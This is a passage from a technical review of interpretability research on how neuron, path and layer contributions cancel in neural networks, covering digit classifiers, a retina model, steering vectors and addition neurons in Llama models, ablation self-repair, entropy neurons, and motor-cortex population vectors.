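The effects in ViT-B were weaker. In each of six trials per layer, Melander and colleagues took ten classes, deleted between 1% and 99% of the channels, and compared the average loss of accuracy on those classes with the loss on other classes. Deleting a whole block of neurons lowers this network's performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream bypasses the block, so the difference could not be much larger than 0.1. With contribution modes, the difference came close to that limit at layer 10. For attention layers, it reached about half the limit, in the last few layers.

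In the deeper half of ViT-B, Melander and colleagues deleted the residual stream channels most prominent in a class's activation mode. This hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself, so the channels most active for a class were apparently working against it. A researcher who compared mean activations between classes would have taken the same channels as evidence for the class.

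### Splitting a neuron's contribution into paths

CODEC assigns one number to each channel, and the underlying measure assigns one to each neuron. An early neuron influences the output by many routes, though, and its contribution is the sum over all of them. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CODEC, developed Complete Path Contribution to measure the routes separately. A path takes one neuron from each layer, from an input pixel to the output. In a network with two hidden layers, the contribution of the path from pixel i through neurons m and n is

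C = ∫ (∂y/∂h_n) · (∂h_n/∂h_m) · (∂h_m/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα) dα

This is one term of the chain rule. The contributions of all paths through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution, and the contributions of all paths in the network add up to the change in the output. Gross contributions of neurons, connections and paths are therefore on the same scale, so we can compare how much cancels at each level.

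In a ReLU network, the derivative from one neuron to the next is the weight between them if the receiving neuron is on, and zero if it is off. The formula for a path's contribution therefore simplifies to the change in the pixel, times the product of the weights along the path, times the fraction of the line from x′ to x on which every neuron in the path is on. The weights determine whether a brighter pixel raises or lowers the output through that path, and the rest of the image determines that fraction.

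### A network with four paths

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea using a toy network with inputs a and b, one hidden neuron c = ab, and output d = a + b − c. Each input reaches the output by a direct path and a path through c.

With a baseline of zero, the inputs along the line are αa and αb. The direct path from a has a derivative of 1 throughout, so it contributes a. On the path through c, the derivative of c with respect to the first input is αb and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1, so the path contributes the integral of −αab, which is −ab/2. The table shows these contributions for a = −1 and b = 2, where the output is 3, and the effect of removing each path alone by resetting its input to zero.

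| Path | Contribution | Value at a = −1, b = 2 | Effect of removing only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | 1 | 2 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | 1 | 2 |
| b → d | b | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | a + b − ab | 3 | 5 |

The two paths from a cancel, so its net contribution is zero. But a still influences the output, because setting a to zero changes the output from 3 to 2.

The last column sums to 5 instead of 3 because it counts the product ab twice. Removing either path through c has an effect of 2 because it switches off the whole product, and then removing the other has an effect of 0. The contribution of 1 is the average of these two effects. Game theorists call such an average, taken over all combinations of the other parts, a Shapley value. Path contributions equal Shapley values in this network, but not always in others.

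Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for single neurons by switching off many combinations of them. Some of their networks had one hidden layer and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. To measure how widely a network spreads its work, they squared each neuron's contribution, so that opposite signs would not cancel, and computed how evenly the squares were distributed. Contributions of 5, −5, 3 and −3 therefore score the same as 5, 5, 3 and 3, although the first set sums to 0 and the second to 16, so the score cannot show whether contributions cancelled. When they kept the signs, they found that networks trained without a penalty on large weights had neurons that helped the network recognise some digits and made it worse at others.

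### A neuron that is active but contributes almost nothing

Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each on MNIST. They looked for a neuron that was often active and important overall but whose activation was a poor predictor of its contribution, and chose neuron 13 in the first hidden layer. This neuron consistently lowers the score for the digit 3 on images of other digits. On images of a 3, its average activation is high, but it contributes almost nothing to that score.

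Liu and colleagues tested whether the neuron's onward connections were weak on these images or cancelled each other out. They split its contribution into the 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths that run from it through the second and third hidden layers. For the score of 3, the positive paths together were about as strong as for the score of 9, which the neuron raises a lot. The negative paths together were about as strong as for the score of 8, which it lowers a lot. The positive and negative totals for 3 nearly cancelled.

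The same ambiguity appeared in the second hidden layer, where many neurons passed on almost no net effect from neuron 13. Some had only weak paths onward, while others had strong paths whose effects nearly cancelled.

Liu and colleagues also tested the integrals by intervening on the paths. For each of the 100 combinations of a digit in the image and an output score, they reset all the positive paths of neuron 13 to their baseline values, then all the negative paths, then all 16,384. The changes in the output closely matched the predicted totals. The positive and negative paths therefore each have a real effect on the output, even when resetting both together changes nothing.

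### How common the cancellation is

Neuron 13 was hand-picked, so Liu and colleagues checked whether it was typical by computing cancellation factors for every neuron in the first hidden layer and all 100 combinations of digit and score. This gave 12,400 cases with a nonzero gross contribution. They calculated the factor both for the 128 connections from each neuron to the next layer and for its 16,384 paths to the output. It was about three times as large for paths as for connections. Two more networks, trained from different random starts, gave nearly identical distributions. Cases with the same net contribution could have very different gross contributions, so both weak effects and strong cancelling ones were present throughout the layer.

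Some increase was certain, because splitting a number into parts can never make the gross smaller. The finding is the size of the increase, which is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If the 128 paths behind each connection had random signs and similar strengths, the gross would grow more than tenfold. A threefold increase is roughly what six to nine such paths would produce. The trained networks may therefore have fewer opposing paths than random networks, or only a few strong paths behind each connection. Comparing them with untrained networks would help show how much of the cancellation comes from learning.

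Liu and colleagues also found that fewer than 0.1% of all paths account for half of the output, compared with around 1% of connections and close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that computation is sparser at the level of paths. This is true as a proportion, but the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. A full account in terms of paths would hide less than one in terms of neurons, but it would be far longer.

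### Excitation and inhibition in a model of the retina

Neuroscientists have known for decades that the retina picks out edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform. Liu and colleagues looked for the same kind of opposition in a convolutional network. The network predicts how strongly 36 of a mouse's ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain, respond to a film of natural scenes. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, and each channel stands for a type of cell. Taking one channel from each layer gives 16 × 16 = 256 paths to every ganglion cell.

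Liu and colleagues examined one cell in detail. The paths through a given channel usually included both excitatory (positive) and inhibitory (negative) ones, which partly cancelled in the channel's total. The totals would therefore not have shown that the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. These inhibitory paths became active when the excitatory paths peaked, which the researchers take as a sign that inhibition shapes each burst of firing rather than constantly suppressing activity.

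To find paths that act together, they applied principal component analysis, which finds patterns that account for as much of the variation over time as possible. Four patterns, which they call circuits, explained 88% of the variance in this cell's path contributions. Unlike CODEC's modes, these circuits include both positive and negative contributions, so they can show excitation and inhibition acting together. The circuits are not especially small. They contain 15, 45, 59 and 70 of the 256 paths, counting only paths with at least 5% of the strength of the strongest.

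A few paths were enough to approximate the cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is a map of how its predicted firing at a given moment would change if each point of the film became slightly brighter. At the time of peak firing, the sum of three paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the full map.

The other cells showed the same features to varying degrees. Four circuits explained a median of 82% of the variance, and the median cancellation factor was 6.2, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8. Inhibition made up 45% of the gross. The cell that Liu and colleagues studied in detail has a factor of about 3, so it has less cancellation than most. The true factors in this network are probably higher, because each of the 256 paths is itself a sum over all positions in the image.

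Circuits also reflected known cell types. Some ganglion cells fire when the light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells). The main circuits of two cells had an average similarity of 0.35 if the cells were of the same type and 0.18 if they were not.

All these figures describe the model, which predicts the living cells only moderately well. For the median cell, the correlation between predicted and recorded firing was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. Even the corrected value leaves well over half of the repeatable variation in firing unexplained, so the circuits are best read as hypotheses about the retina that physiologists could test.

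### Sums at every level

The results from MNIST and the retina show that the problem with population summaries also applies to single neurons. Even if a researcher lists each neuron's contribution instead of averaging over neurons, each contribution is still a sum of effects. A contribution near zero may hide strong effects on later neurons that cancel on that input, and deleting one of those later neurons could stop them from cancelling.

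Averaging over images can conceal effects in the same way. Liu and colleagues measured the paths between attention heads in two blocks of ViT-B, using 50 ImageNet photographs of pill bottles. Among the paths that ran through a head in both blocks, the positive and negative totals were similar in size and nearly cancelled. These paths formed recurring patterns that varied in strength between photographs and sometimes reversed sign. Averaging over the 50 photographs would understate such a pattern, even if a researcher kept every path separate.

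### Choice of baseline

Every contribution in these studies accounts for part of the difference between two outputs, so it depends on the baseline. In the toy network, the net contribution of *a* is zero when the input moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 2). If the baseline is (0, 2) instead, only *a* changes. Its direct path still contributes −1, but the path through *c* now contributes 2, so the net is 1. Both answers are correct, because the first applies to a rise in the output from 0 to 3 and the second to a rise from 2 to 3.

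On MNIST, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis of neuron 13 with grey, white and average images in place of the black baseline. The positive and negative totals hardly changed, though their small net total shifted somewhat. The lists of strongest paths mostly overlapped by more than 80%, but on a few images nearly all the paths changed sign. Because neuron 13 is in the first hidden layer, its total input changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the image, so its activation can only rise or only fall. If its activation on the image is between its activations on two baselines, it rises from one baseline and falls from the other, which reverses the sign of every path.

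In the retina model, the median cancellation factor was 6.2 when the baseline was the film's average frame, 6.4 when it was a black screen and 8.2 when it was a grey screen. Cancellation was therefore strong with all three baselines, although its size varied. For nearly silent neurons, the gross and net contributions are more informative than their ratio.

### Small networks

The evidence on paths between single neurons comes from small networks that recognise digits. The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues wrote a search program that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. For each partial path, the program keeps an upper limit on the strength of any continuation, and it always extends the most promising partial path. It found the 100,000 strongest paths in the 12-layer network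 in 11 minutes on a laptop, using 80 gigabytes of memory.

This level of detail is not yet feasible for larger models. A single table of derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, would take up 2.5 terabytes. For ViT-B and the retina model, Liu and colleagues grouped neurons into heads or channels, which can hide cancellation inside each group. Contributions of whole neurons take much less computation. Melander and colleagues computed them for a language model with 5.4 billion parameters in about eight seconds per short text, but have not yet looked for modes in it.

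### An order parameter for layers

A very different approach reduces each layer to its mean activation. In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) used measures from brain research to follow image classifiers during training. They recorded the mean activation of four layers after each epoch (one pass through the training data), which gave four curves of 25 to 58 points. They used the Hilbert transform, a standard signal-processing method, to assign each curve a phase at every epoch, and then computed the order parameter R over the four phases. Phase here means where a layer's average is in its rise and fall during training, not the shift of a wave in a neuron's weights. R is therefore 1 when the four averages rise and fall together. With only four phases, chance alone typically gives an R of about 0.5.

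La Quang and colleagues use the variability of R over time as one measure and combine it with another, called integration, which is high when fluctuations in the layer averages persist to a particular degree. They make three main claims, based on nine combinations of network and data set:

- Integration distinguishes an easier task, CIFAR-10 (images in 10 classes), from a harder one, CIFAR-100 (100 classes). It averaged 0.83 to 0.98 on the first and 0.06 to 0.30 on the second.
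- The combined index may settle down before accuracy stops improving. In one network, DenseNet-121, it did so at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy levelled off.
- The relation between the two measures points to different styles of training, which they sort into four types.

Integration comes from the separate curves, so the first claim doesn't depend on the order parameter. The claim may also have a simpler explanation, because no network in the study trained on both data sets, and the runs lasted 55 to 58 epochs on CIFAR-100 but 25 to 38 on CIFAR-10. The task, the network and the length of the curves therefore all differ at once. The evidence for the early warning is mixed. ResNet-18 never fell below the same threshold, and a pretrained vision transformer did so only at epoch 13, although its accuracy had levelled off by epoch 4. La Quang and colleagues trained each network once, call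 their work exploratory, and say that they derived the four types from the same nine runs that illustrate them.

They also acknowledge that a mean over a layer can't capture differences within it. Because the curves leave out the outgoing weights, training could reverse the sign of every contribution a layer makes without changing its mean activation, its phase or R.

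## Observations in large language models

Large language models have too many paths to measure one at a time, so much of the research on them relies on summaries such as the difference-in-means direction.

### Building and testing a steering vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a standard steering recipe on Llama 2-7B-Chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the answer that matches the behaviour and "No" as the one that doesn't. The recipe has four steps:

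1. Run the model on question i with the matching answer attached and record the residual stream at layer 13. Do the same with the non-matching answer.
2. Subtract the non-matching vector from the matching one to get a difference, Δ_i.
3. Average the differences over 250 questions: s = (1/n) Σ Δ_i.
4. On a new question, add λs to the residual stream at layer 13. The multiplier λ is usually 1.

The researchers tested s on 500 other questions by comparing the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers. Steering succeeds on a question if it raises the matching answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

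Steering vectors made from training prompts written in seven different ways all had a positive average effect. On the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average shift was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, depending on the type of prompt, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by between 8 and 23. Other researchers have found usable directions for sentiment, refusal and truth, including Marks and Tegmark's truth direction.

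The average effect of steering hides a lot of variation. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% for the behaviour that was steered most reliably to 50% for the least reliable.

### Disagreement between inputs

Braun and colleagues could predict these failures from the individual differences. When the Δ_i for a behaviour pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity with s, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way. For the behaviours hardest to steer, many differences were nearly at right angles to s.

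Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their average, s, is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second coordinates cancel. In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun divided the length of each difference by the length of s, which gives 5/3 here. The average of this ratio has the same form as a cancellation factor, but the cancellation is between inputs. The ratio was visibly higher for behaviours that were hard to steer.

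The ratio and the cosine similarity measure nearly the same thing. Taking the dot product of s with its own definition gives

‖s‖ = (1/n) Σ ‖Δ_i‖ cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between Δ_i and s. If the differences all have about the same length, the average cosine is therefore about one divided by the average ratio. With 250 unrelated directions it would be about 1/√250, or 0.06, because each difference is itself a small part of s.

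Collecting more questions doesn't solve the problem. Braun found that for most behaviours, a vector built from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. An average can be stable even if it describes few of the items in it. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

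### Inputs or neurons?

The average in step 3 runs over inputs and keeps all 4,096 coordinates separate, and step 4 adds all of them to the residual stream. Neither step sums over neurons, so this is not the kind of cancellation found in modular addition.

Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, like turning the axes of a graph, also shows this. The rotation preserves the differences' lengths and the angles between them, so their agreement with s stays the same. But it changes each coordinate's share of a dot product and the gross contribution. Low agreement therefore shows that the inputs differ from one another, but not whether neurons cancel.

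Averaging over inputs only partly explains why some questions move the wrong way. If "Yes" were the matching answer to every question and the later layers were linear, adding s would change the logit difference by the same amount on every question, so none could move the wrong way while the average moved the right way. So either it matters that the matching answer varies between questions, or the later layers respond differently to the same vector on different questions. Braun favours an explanation of the second kind, that one fixed direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

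Using s to classify activations involves a sum over coordinates. Braun projected the activations onto the line between the two class means, then divided the distance between the projected means by the typical spread of the projected activations. This ratio, called d′, also predicted steering success well. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along this line but were completely separated along a direction found by linear discriminant analysis, which also takes the shape of each class into account.

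Braun fitted the discriminant to the same 1,000 activations that it then separated. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, some direction can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if their labels are random, so the separation doesn't show that the sum along s had cancelled useful information. Only a test on new activations would show whether the discriminant's direction contains real information. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that no linear predictor can beat a constant when the class means are exactly equal, but these class means were not equal.

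### Mean-centring

The average of a language model's activations over ordinary text, c, is far from zero, and it makes up most of the average over any particular kind of text. Suppose two coordinates average (10, 1) on fantasy stories and (10, −1) on sports reports. The cosine similarity of these averages is 0.98, although the texts have little in common. Mean-centring subtracts c, here (10, 0), from both, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

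A difference-in-means vector doesn't need this correction because c drops out:

(μ⁺ − c) − (μ⁻ − c) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means. If the classes are the same size and c is their joint average, μ⁺ − c is half of the difference-in-means vector μ⁺ − μ⁻. Mean-centring is therefore most useful when a researcher has examples of a behaviour but no natural opposite to subtract.

It also gives projections a sensible zero point. Braun measures an activation vector a from the midpoint μ of the two class means, using

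κ = 2(a − μ)·s / ‖s‖²

so that the positive mean is at 1 and the negative mean at −1. But centring can't recover what the dot product loses. In the earlier example with two neurons and v = (2, −2), the midpoint was (2, 2). An input with activations (5, 5) becomes (3, 3) after centring and still scores zero.

### How Llama adds hours and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, gives the clearest view of individual neurons working together in a large model. Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, which suggested that the model might instead add on a 12-month clock.

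To locate the addition, the researchers looked for small sets of directions in the residual stream that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested each set by copying only the activations' components along those directions from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the answer December. These swaps worked at least 93% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18, for both the starting point and the offset in all three cyclic tasks. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer instead.

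Feucht and colleagues then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, and this kind of copying worked at least 40% of the time in every cyclic task. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. It produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. Even when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the hidden sum was often right. The results for weekdays only made sense if Monday counted as 5, and the researchers say they don't understand why.

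### The 28 addition neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the set of directions that holds the answer:

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

R is the matrix that picks out those directions, so ω is 1 if the neuron writes only along them and 0 if it writes nothing along them. Most neurons in layer 18 scored low. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, met it for ordinary addition. All 16 neurons that met it for months and all 15 for weekdays were among those 28, as were 25 of the 26 for hours.

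Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and not a 12-month or 24-hour cycle. For each period T, the researchers trained two linear probes on ordinary sums, one to read cos(2πn/T) from the residual stream and the other to read sin(2πn/T), where n is the sum. The directions of the two probes span a Fourier plane, in which n appears as a point at the angle 360° × n/T. A neuron with period T writes mostly to the plane with the same period, so we can draw its output as an arrow in that plane. Its activation sets the length of the arrow, and reverses it if negative. (Unlike ReLU neurons, these neurons can have negative activations, because each multiplies two separate readings of its input.)

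For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The correct angles are 0° for period 2, 144° for period 5, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20. In each plane, the neurons' vectors added up to one that pointed in roughly the correct direction.

These four angles determine the sum only up to a multiple of 20, because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 20, so they would be the same for 2 and 42. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt, so other parts of the model presumably help distinguish 22 from 2. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

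The neurons with short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. When the researchers set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

They also intervened on all 28 neurons at once. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for offsets within one cycle, or for numbers up to 100 in ordinary addition.

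| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Zeroing the 28 neurons did far more damage than zeroing every other neuron in the layer. Reversing their signs was worse still, although it left the size of every activation unchanged. This is because reversing the signs turns the arrow in each plane by 180°, which adds 5 to the sum in the plane for period 10 and adds 10 in the plane for period 20. Adding 10 should leave the period-10 angle unchanged, so no single number fits all the planes.

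Steering along the probe directions also changed the answers in all four tasks, which supports the idea that the model uses these angles. But the researchers had to make the new arrows ten times as long as the originals, and the results varied by prompt, with steering mostly failing on "three months after January".

### What a sum over these neurons would show

On a single prompt, the sum of the arrows in one plane gives the answer, up to a multiple of the period, but doesn't show how the neurons computed it. An arrow of length 2 at 72° could come from one neuron, or from two neurons with arrows of length 2 at 12° and 132° whose sideways parts cancel. The sum also doesn't show where the neurons get their information. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting hour mainly through one set of weights and the offset through another, then multiply the two readings. The other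 11 mix both inputs in at least one reading.

Adding up the output vectors of all 28 neurons would still preserve the answer, because the planes for different periods are almost at right angles and the vectors don't interfere. But the mean activation of the 28 neurons is a single number with no information about where the vectors point, so it would show neither the answer nor the method. For the two parity neurons, the parts of the output vectors that matter for the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.997, so a researcher who looked only at the weights would think the neurons do the same thing. But they write in opposite directions because one of them always has a negative activation.

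Averaging over prompts would hide even more. If the sum takes ten consecutive values equally often, the ideal arrows for period 10 are evenly spaced around the circle and average to zero. A researcher who ranked neurons by their mean contribution could then miss the neurons whose removal cuts accuracy from 95% to 24%.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), removing certain neurons raised the right answer's average lead in logits across prompts but lowered accuracy, probably because a few prompts gained a lot. For example, if one prompt in ten gains 20 logits and two others fall from +1 to −1, the average rises by 1.6 while accuracy falls by 20 percentage points.

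The arrows in *Arithmetic in the Wild* fit the description of distributed cancellation, because several neurons' arrows point in different directions but add up to one in the right direction. The paper does not report the total length of the individual arrows alongside the length of their sum, so the amount of cancellation is unknown.

### Compensation after ablation

A common way to find out what a component does is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or an average value. This measures a net effect, because the rest of the network may respond. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that after they ablated one layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, other layers made up for part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple equation for it:

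change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the component) + self-repair

If the two terms are about equal, ablation changes almost nothing and an important component looks useless.

Self-repair sounds like a reaction to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the core, the researchers varied its true-or-false signal by a factor λ. The intact model has λ = 1, removing the signal gives λ = 0, and replacing it with the signal for the opposite answer gives λ = −1. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict, and for 68 of them the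 contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate values of λ not used in the fit.

Suppose the core contributes 5λ and a counterweight contributes 1 − 3λ, where λ scales the core's signal. In the intact model (λ = 1), they contribute 5 and −2, for a net of 3. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) changes these to 0 and 1, so the output falls by only 2, although the core was contributing 5. The counterweight's increase of 3 is self-repair, but the counterweight has followed the same rule throughout. A real example is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, which contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +3.9 when the researchers strongly reversed the core's signal.

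Here, individual neurons in the intact model cancel each other, so a net measure at λ = 1 would understate both the positive and the negative contributions. But a negative slope alone doesn't prove such cancellation. A neuron that contributes 4 − λ also has a negative slope, yet it supports the verdict both before and after the damage.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these possibilities for attention heads by dividing self-repair into weaker suppression, larger contributions from the other remaining components, and the effect of normalisation. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, self-repair came to 0.97 logits, of which the other components supplied 0.51. With twenty or more heads ablated, those components supplied at least twice as much as weaker suppression did. Weaker suppression therefore explains part of self-repair in that model, but not most of it. The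 proportion of counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found may not be typical, since they tested only directions linked to words about truth or falsehood, and only on one task.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons can also look unimportant in a net measure, but for a different reason. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these neurons, which are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights but barely change any logit directly. Because training penalises large weights, the researchers suspected that the neurons had some other use. They are named for their effect on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

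Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation step, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. These neurons write to directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

Suppose the useful part of the residual stream has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so LayerNorm shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size. A token that led by 3 logits now leads by 1.8, and the odds in its favour fall from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the model makes the same top prediction with less confidence.

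Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The team also found entropy neurons in several other model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

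Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm and found that entropy neurons became inactive, as we would expect if their effect depends on LayerNorm. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons is more likely than ablating random neurons to change whether a model answers from its context or from stored knowledge. This is a little surprising, because shrinking all the logits equally can't change which token ranks first. Perhaps the small direct effects of these neurons matter when two answers are almost tied.

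Net measures also miss entropy neurons, but not because neurons cancel each other out. An entropy neuron's direct contribution to each logit is small by itself, so measuring the gross contribution misses it too. To find it, a researcher has to let the normalisation change.

### How much cancellation has been measured

The broadest evidence of opposition inside language models comes from comparing layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream and found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. If two successive additions have the same length, the later one undoes about a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show this pattern. Where it does occur, it was absent early in training and appeared later.

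Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) tested this idea on the contributions of single neurons in seven models. Harmful contributions, meaning those that raise the model's loss, made up 34% to 40% of what a layer's neurons wrote. But the next layer weakened harmful and helpful contributions at almost the same rate, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. The opposition between layers is therefore real, but it doesn't seem to target harmful contributions specifically. We also can't convert the 34% to 40% into a cancellation factor, because it is a share of the amount written, not of the effect on the loss.

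Ahmad and colleagues cite work by Oskin on 18 models, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large in total as those supporting it. This ratio implies little cancellation in the token's raw logit. If the supporting contributions total 1 and the opposing ones total 7, the gross is 8 and the net is −6, so the gross is only 1.3 times the size of the net. But a raw logit has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities depend on the gaps between tokens' logits, for which the factor could be much larger or smaller.

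Suppression can be hard to detect. In the models studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the negative contributions to a token looked no different from those to a control token. The paper cites a much clearer case from a transformer with only four layers, in which later components remove almost all of one head's output.

Researchers have measured opposition between single neurons in large language models, but only for particular tasks and selected neurons. Liu and colleagues measured the gross and net contributions of every neuron in a layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, but none of the language model studies does this. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that cancellation is as common in language models as in that network.

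Feucht and colleagues did not test the addition neurons in Llama for the phase alignment or evenly spread phases found in modular addition. Even spacing would be hard to establish with so few neurons. The group with period 5 has six, and six arrows pointing in random directions typically have a resultant length of about 0.4, so only a value far below that would be evidence of even spacing.

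## Recordings from brains and models of neural rhythms

In the 1980s, long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, neuroscientists found they could add up the activity of a large group of neurons in a way that recovers information a plain average loses.

### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, each in a different direction. They recorded 282 neurons in the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement. For 224 of these neurons, the firing rate was roughly b + k cos A, where A is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, in which it fires fastest. The baseline b and the strength k varied from neuron to neuron. None of the 282 neurons fired for just one or two neighbouring directions.

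To combine the 224 neurons, the researchers subtracted each neuron's baseline from its firing rate and multiplied the result by an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. They then added these arrows to get the population vector. A neuron that fires below its baseline contributes an arrow opposite to its preferred direction.

Imagine four neurons that control movement on a flat surface, each with b = 20 and k = 10 spikes per second:

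| Preferred direction | Rate for a movement at 0° | Rate for a movement at 60° | Arrow for the movement at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 | 25 | (5, 0) |
| 90° | 20 | 28.66 | (0, 8.66) |
| 180° | 10 | 15 | (5, 0) |
| 270° | 20 | 11.34 | (0, 8.66) |
| Mean rate, or sum of arrows | 20 | 20 | (10, 17.32) |

The mean rate is 20 for every movement, so it contains no information about direction. The arrows add up to (10, 17.32), which points at 60°.

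The algebra resembles that of modular addition. If θ is the direction of the movement and c is a neuron's preferred direction, the neuron's arrow is

k cos(θ − c) · exp(ic) = (k/2) · {exp(iθ) + exp(i(2c − θ))}

The first term points along the movement, whatever c is. The second cancels in the sum if k is the same for every neuron and the mean of exp(i2c) is zero. The mean rate is flat if the mean of exp(ic), the population phasor of the preferred directions, is zero. So the arrangement that makes the mean rate useless does not harm the population vector. The population vector is a relation-first average because it combines each neuron's rate with that neuron's preferred direction before summing.

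A larger study, *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), used 475 neurons from two monkeys. On average, the population vector was 14.6° away from the true direction, whereas a random direction in space would be 90° away. This vector was calculated using rates from the fitted cosines. With the recorded rates, minus each neuron's average, the error was 16.1°.

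The error rose to 34.1° when Georgopoulos and colleagues used the recorded rates without subtracting anything. Each neuron's baseline then adds an arrow that is the same for every movement, and these arrows cancel only if the preferred directions balance. They proved that the population vector is exactly right if preferred directions are uniformly distributed, tuning is symmetric around them, and neither the baseline nor the strength of tuning depends on preferred direction. Raw rates would also work under these conditions, so the larger error suggests that the baseline arrows did not fully cancel in the recorded sample.

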